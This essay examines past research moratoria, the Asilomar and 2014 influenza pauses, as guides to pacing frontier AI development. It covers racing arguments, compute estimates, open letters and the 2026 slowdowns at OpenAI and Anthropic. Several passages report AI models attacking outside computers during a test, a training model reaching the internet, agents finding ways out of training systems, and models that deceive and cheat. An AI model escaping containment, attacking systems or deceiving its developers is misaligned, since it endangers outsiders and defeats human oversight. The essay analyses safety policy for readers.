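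These conditions weakened as companies entered the field. In 1978 several groups were competing to make human insulin in bacteria. A Harvard team had to take its experiment to a military laboratory in England, which had the containment required for human DNA. Genentech, a start-up, assembled the insulin gene from chemicals, which let it avoid the strictest rules, and it finished first. A limit on AI capability research would likewise reward a company that could do much the same work in a form the limit didn't cover.

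Frontier AI has few developers today, but they share no common funder who could cut them off. Like the biologists, AI researchers can answer some safety questions by experiment, such as whether a model can break out of a closed computer system. But they have no equivalent of the polyoma experiment to test whether a much stronger model would turn against its developers.

Critics of Asilomar object that the scientists made their task manageable by leaving out the hardest questions. The organisers kept biological weapons and the genetic alteration of people off the agenda. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that scientists alone had decided to impose the moratorium and then to lift it. In *Molecular Politics* (1994), the historian Susan Wright argued that biologists kept control of the problem by treating it as one of laboratory accidents. The omission of weapons looks especially bad in hindsight,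 because the Soviet Union was then starting a secret programme to engineer more dangerous germs.

The organisers could answer that 140 people would never have settled all that in a few days. But outsiders were able to help with the narrower question. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT for several months while a panel of residents studied them. The panel let the work go ahead with some extra safeguards. AI companies that run their own pauses will probably also focus on how to build the next model safely and leave aside whether the public wants it.

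### A longer pause that settled less

In October 2014 the US government stopped new funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more deadly or easier to spread among mammals. The decision followed a series of accidents in federal laboratories and years of argument over experiments that had made bird flu spread between ferrets. The pause stopped 21 projects, but over the next three years the NIH let ten of them continue because it judged them important for public health.

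The NIH hired a consultancy, Gryphon Scientific, to compare the risks and benefits of such research. In an analysis of more than a thousand pages, Gryphon identified which changes to a virus would add most to the danger. But there were few good records of how often laboratory workers make mistakes, so Gryphon could compare the risks of different experiments more confidently than it could estimate how likely any of them was to start a pandemic. An advisory board concluded in 2016 that only a small part of the research raised serious concern, and in December 2017 the government lifted the pause and introduced a new review process for that part.

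This pause lasted more than five times as long as the biologists' moratorium. It produced a procedure but didn't settle whether the experiments were worth the risk, and in May 2025 President Trump again suspended federal funding for dangerous work of this kind. The question was hard to settle partly because the answer depended on rare accidents and on what a malicious person might do with the results, neither of which scientists could test in a laboratory. Much of the disagreement over advanced AI is also about risks that researchers can't test this way. Anyone planning a pause should therefore ask which question the extra time is meant to answer, and whether anyone knows how to answer it.

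### The argument over racing

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that countries should not race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as the best people at every kind of mental work. If racing doubles the pace of development, safety researchers have half as long to learn from each generation of models before a stronger one replaces it. Competition also draws people and AI agents from safety work into capability work.

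The two effects multiply. Suppose 100 safety researchers have eight months with each generation of models, or 800 researcher-months in total. If a race cuts the time to four months and capability teams hire away 20 of the researchers, only 320 researcher-months remain.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that much safety research is useful only to a developer that can stop. A test that shows a model is dangerous achieves little if competition forces the developer to release it anyway.

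People who oppose slowing down reply that it would also slow safety research, which needs frontier models. A result from a weak model may not hold for a strong one, and strong models can do some of the research. Amodei, the head of Anthropic, accepts this argument about the past in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when trying to learn about alignment from the available models would have been like studying human psychology in bacteria. But he thinks today's models can deceive and cheat well enough for researchers to learn a great deal from them. He believes slowing down could greatly reduce the danger if it gave researchers "an extra year or two" for alignment work.

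That is a good answer to someone who thinks there is nothing to study yet, but it doesn't show that studying today's models for a year would reveal the faults of much stronger ones. Researchers could get some of both benefits by training a model, studying it thoroughly and only then training the next. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also point out that laws and international agreements take time, and that better models do little to speed them up.

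The most important factor in this dispute is how much safety research achieves in the extra time. If it achieves too little, slowing capability work can even increase the danger, as in Gan's model.

### If rivals continue

The most common objection is that a developer or country that slows down will lose to one that doesn't. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum model this as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither raced. They give each side 3 points if neither races. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Advocates of racing might give each side 2 points if both race, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower this to 1 because of the dangers.

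With those numbers, racing is still the better choice for each side. A country whose rival races gets 1 point by racing and 0 by holding back. They therefore also argue that winning may be worth less than people think, because a small lead might not bring lasting dominance and a rival could steal the winning model. If winning alone were worth less than 3 points, a country that expected its rival to hold back would do better to hold back too. Agreements and ways to check them could then work, because each side would mainly need reassurance that the other would hold back.

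Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the United States can slow down even if China doesn't. He estimates that American developers have about nine times as much AI compute as Chinese ones. A leading American developer has perhaps 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart, which he thinks lets it do research about 1.9 times as fast at the same level of capability. On those figures, the American company could match its rival's pace with about 29 percent of its compute and use the rest for safety, security and customers. Slowing down would also give American developers time to protect their models from theft, which could otherwise quickly erase any lead.

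This argument depends on the United States keeping its advantage in chips. It also applies much better to the worry about China than to the worry about American competitors, because OpenAI and Anthropic have no such lead over each other. Geoffrey Irving, the head of Resolution, responded to the worry about American competitors in July by saying that each leading company has a "unilateral slowdown button" that slows the others too, according to Transformer's *The AI slowdown is coming*. He presumably had in mind how much each company's pace depends on fear of the others. The idea is plausible, but the pauses of 2026 have shown little sign of this effect so far.

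Delay also postpones benefits. Amodei, who supports slowing down, writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could prevent half of those deaths, 15 million more people would die during a six-month delay, or about 0.2 percent of the people alive today. By this estimate, the delay would save lives overall if it cut the chance of AI killing everyone by more than 0.2 percentage points.

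Someone who thinks the danger is tiny, or that the delay wouldn't reduce it, can reasonably reject that trade. The assumption that AI could prevent half of all deaths is also extremely optimistic. Parrack's version of pacing would sacrifice less, because people would keep using existing models while companies slowed research.

### From outside appeals to an insiders' letter

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, but no leading developer paused. The institute's 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence gathered over 50,000 signatures, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*.

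In "Pacing the Frontier", a letter of 28 July 2026, AI company employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI research. The first signatories worked at companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. OpenAI and Anthropic themselves also endorsed the letter, as thezvi noted the next day in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

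It asked for less than the 2023 letter had. Its signatories wanted the means to slow down if that became necessary, but didn't ask anyone to slow down immediately. That probably made it easier for executives to sign. The journalist Garrison Lovely called a pause button welcome but wholly inadequate.

Amodei went further in his September essay and called for slower progress now, because AI had begun to speed up AI research and OpenAI's models had attacked outside computers during a test in July. He proposed embedded evaluators, then common limits among companies in democratic countries, and finally coordination with authoritarian governments. He conceded that companies would need government support for some kinds of cooperation, because an agreement between competitors to slow down could break the law. Sam Altman had already worried publicly about how developers could pace their work without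 appearing to collude.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI had already paused some of its work by then. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported in July that, according to Altman, the attack had forced the company to stop training. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave a second reason, early evidence that the company's forthcoming Astra model might have critical hacking skills.

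| | OpenAI, summer | OpenAI, September | Anthropic, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The July attack and Astra's hacking skills | A model in training reached the internet | No incident |
| What stopped | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release, the largest planned run, and many tasks in which models used tools | Training of the most advanced models | Start of pretraining for the next model |
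| Length | Two weeks for models meant for release; longer for other work | Until 1 October | At least six weeks, until January |
| What moved to safety | Safety work got priority for secured machines | Much compute went on searching for escape routes | Staff moved to security and monitoring |

The summer pause shows how stopping capability work can stop safety work too. OpenAI had frozen many tasks that let models run code or use tools, and safety researchers need such tasks for their experiments. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company gave safety and alignment work priority as it moved tasks to more secure machines. OpenAI also expanded its monitoring, which added an estimated 20 percent to the compute used by the monitored models. It restarted its largest planned run on 28 August, according to its *Path to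 Astra*, and began releasing Astra the following week.

*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) described the company's slowdown as a shift of resources towards safety. OpenAI hasn't published how many people or chips it moved, so outsiders can't tell how large the shift was. According to The Insider's *OpenAI объявила о замедлении разработки ИИ после сбоя в контроле над агентами*, the company also wouldn't say when the slowdown began or when it would end.

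The second pause followed an incident on 20 September. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped training its most advanced models for the rest of the month. AI agents then searched its training systems for ways out and found weaknesses in almost every service that still connected those systems to the internet, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, using stored copies of web pages rather than live internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, adds that the company was holding back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, and now required stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training.

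This pause lasted less than two weeks, but OpenAI used it to answer a specific question and changed how it trained its models as a result. That makes it the closest of the three to the biologists' experience. But OpenAI learned mostly about containment. Better containment protects outsiders while researchers study a model, but it doesn't make the model more inclined to behave well.

Anthropic's delay had no such trigger. It postponed pretraining from November to January and will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. The extra staff helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security issues. That count doesn't show how many of the issues mattered, and the company has reported much less about what alignment researchers gained.

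Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that only Anthropic knows when it had planned to start pretraining. It accepts that there was a delay, because the company had already disclosed one in its prospectus, where a false statement could bring legal trouble. It also points out that Anthropic continued to release models. Claude Opus 5.5 came out on 22 September, ten days after Amodei's essay and while OpenAI's training was paused. A six-week delay to pretraining may also slow progress by less than six weeks, since capability researchers can keep improving algorithms and existing models in the meantime.

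### Fourteen days

Amodei announced another limit on 30 November. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research meant to make future models more capable, though it can still use the model for safety work. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) also proposes that the law include speed limits to prevent AI from improving itself without restraint. It recommends a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, several times longer than Anthropic's.

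The Straits Times reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. So even if Anthropic used no AI for capability research during the 14 days, it would lose only about a week of progress per model. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes there may be six more generations of Claude once AI begins to improve itself in earnest. Six such waits would add about six weeks. Waits of 60 to 90 days would add six to nine months, still less than the year or two Amodei hoped for. The rule would delay progress more if AI did more of the research, and less if older models could do nearly as well as the new one.

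Häggström thinks the offer is hopelessly inadequate and wants developers to stop altogether. Amodei considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might get ahead. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi asks Amodei whether he would want a pause if every relevant party joined it. His answer would show whether he objects mainly to stopping alone or to stopping at all. thezvi also notes that Amodei promises to stop if Anthropic can't build AI safely but doesn't explain how the company would find that out.

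An official or funder can judge a pause partly by whether the developer says beforehand what will stop, which safety questions staff will work on, and what result would justify starting again. It is a bad sign if the developer gives only a restart date, or if its capability teams spend the pause preparing the next training run while safety researchers wait for computing power.

### Washington and Beijing

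The US government has not adopted a policy of slowing capability research. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto recounts that Trump rejected a slowdown in September and said that "whoever wins AI wins". The voluntary White House accord that followed sets no limit on the speed of research.

Even so, the government may slow some companies without calling it pacing. Transformer argued in July that a June executive order had in effect created a licensing system for new models. But such rules mostly delay releases, and a company can keep building stronger models for its own use. Elon Musk made a similar distinction when he backed Amodei. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he thought research was unlikely to slow but companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them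 would not prevent accidents like those at OpenAI, which happened during testing and training.

The United States and China agreed in September to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents and to hold further talks on AI. These steps could help if an accident in one country threatened the other, but they don't limit how fast either country develops AI. China has reason to distrust Amodei's plan for pacing AI development, because he wants the United States to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips during the talks. The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called his plan an attempt to curb China's AI development. A treaty would need to offer China something better than permanent second place, and each government would need a way to check how the other was using its data centres.
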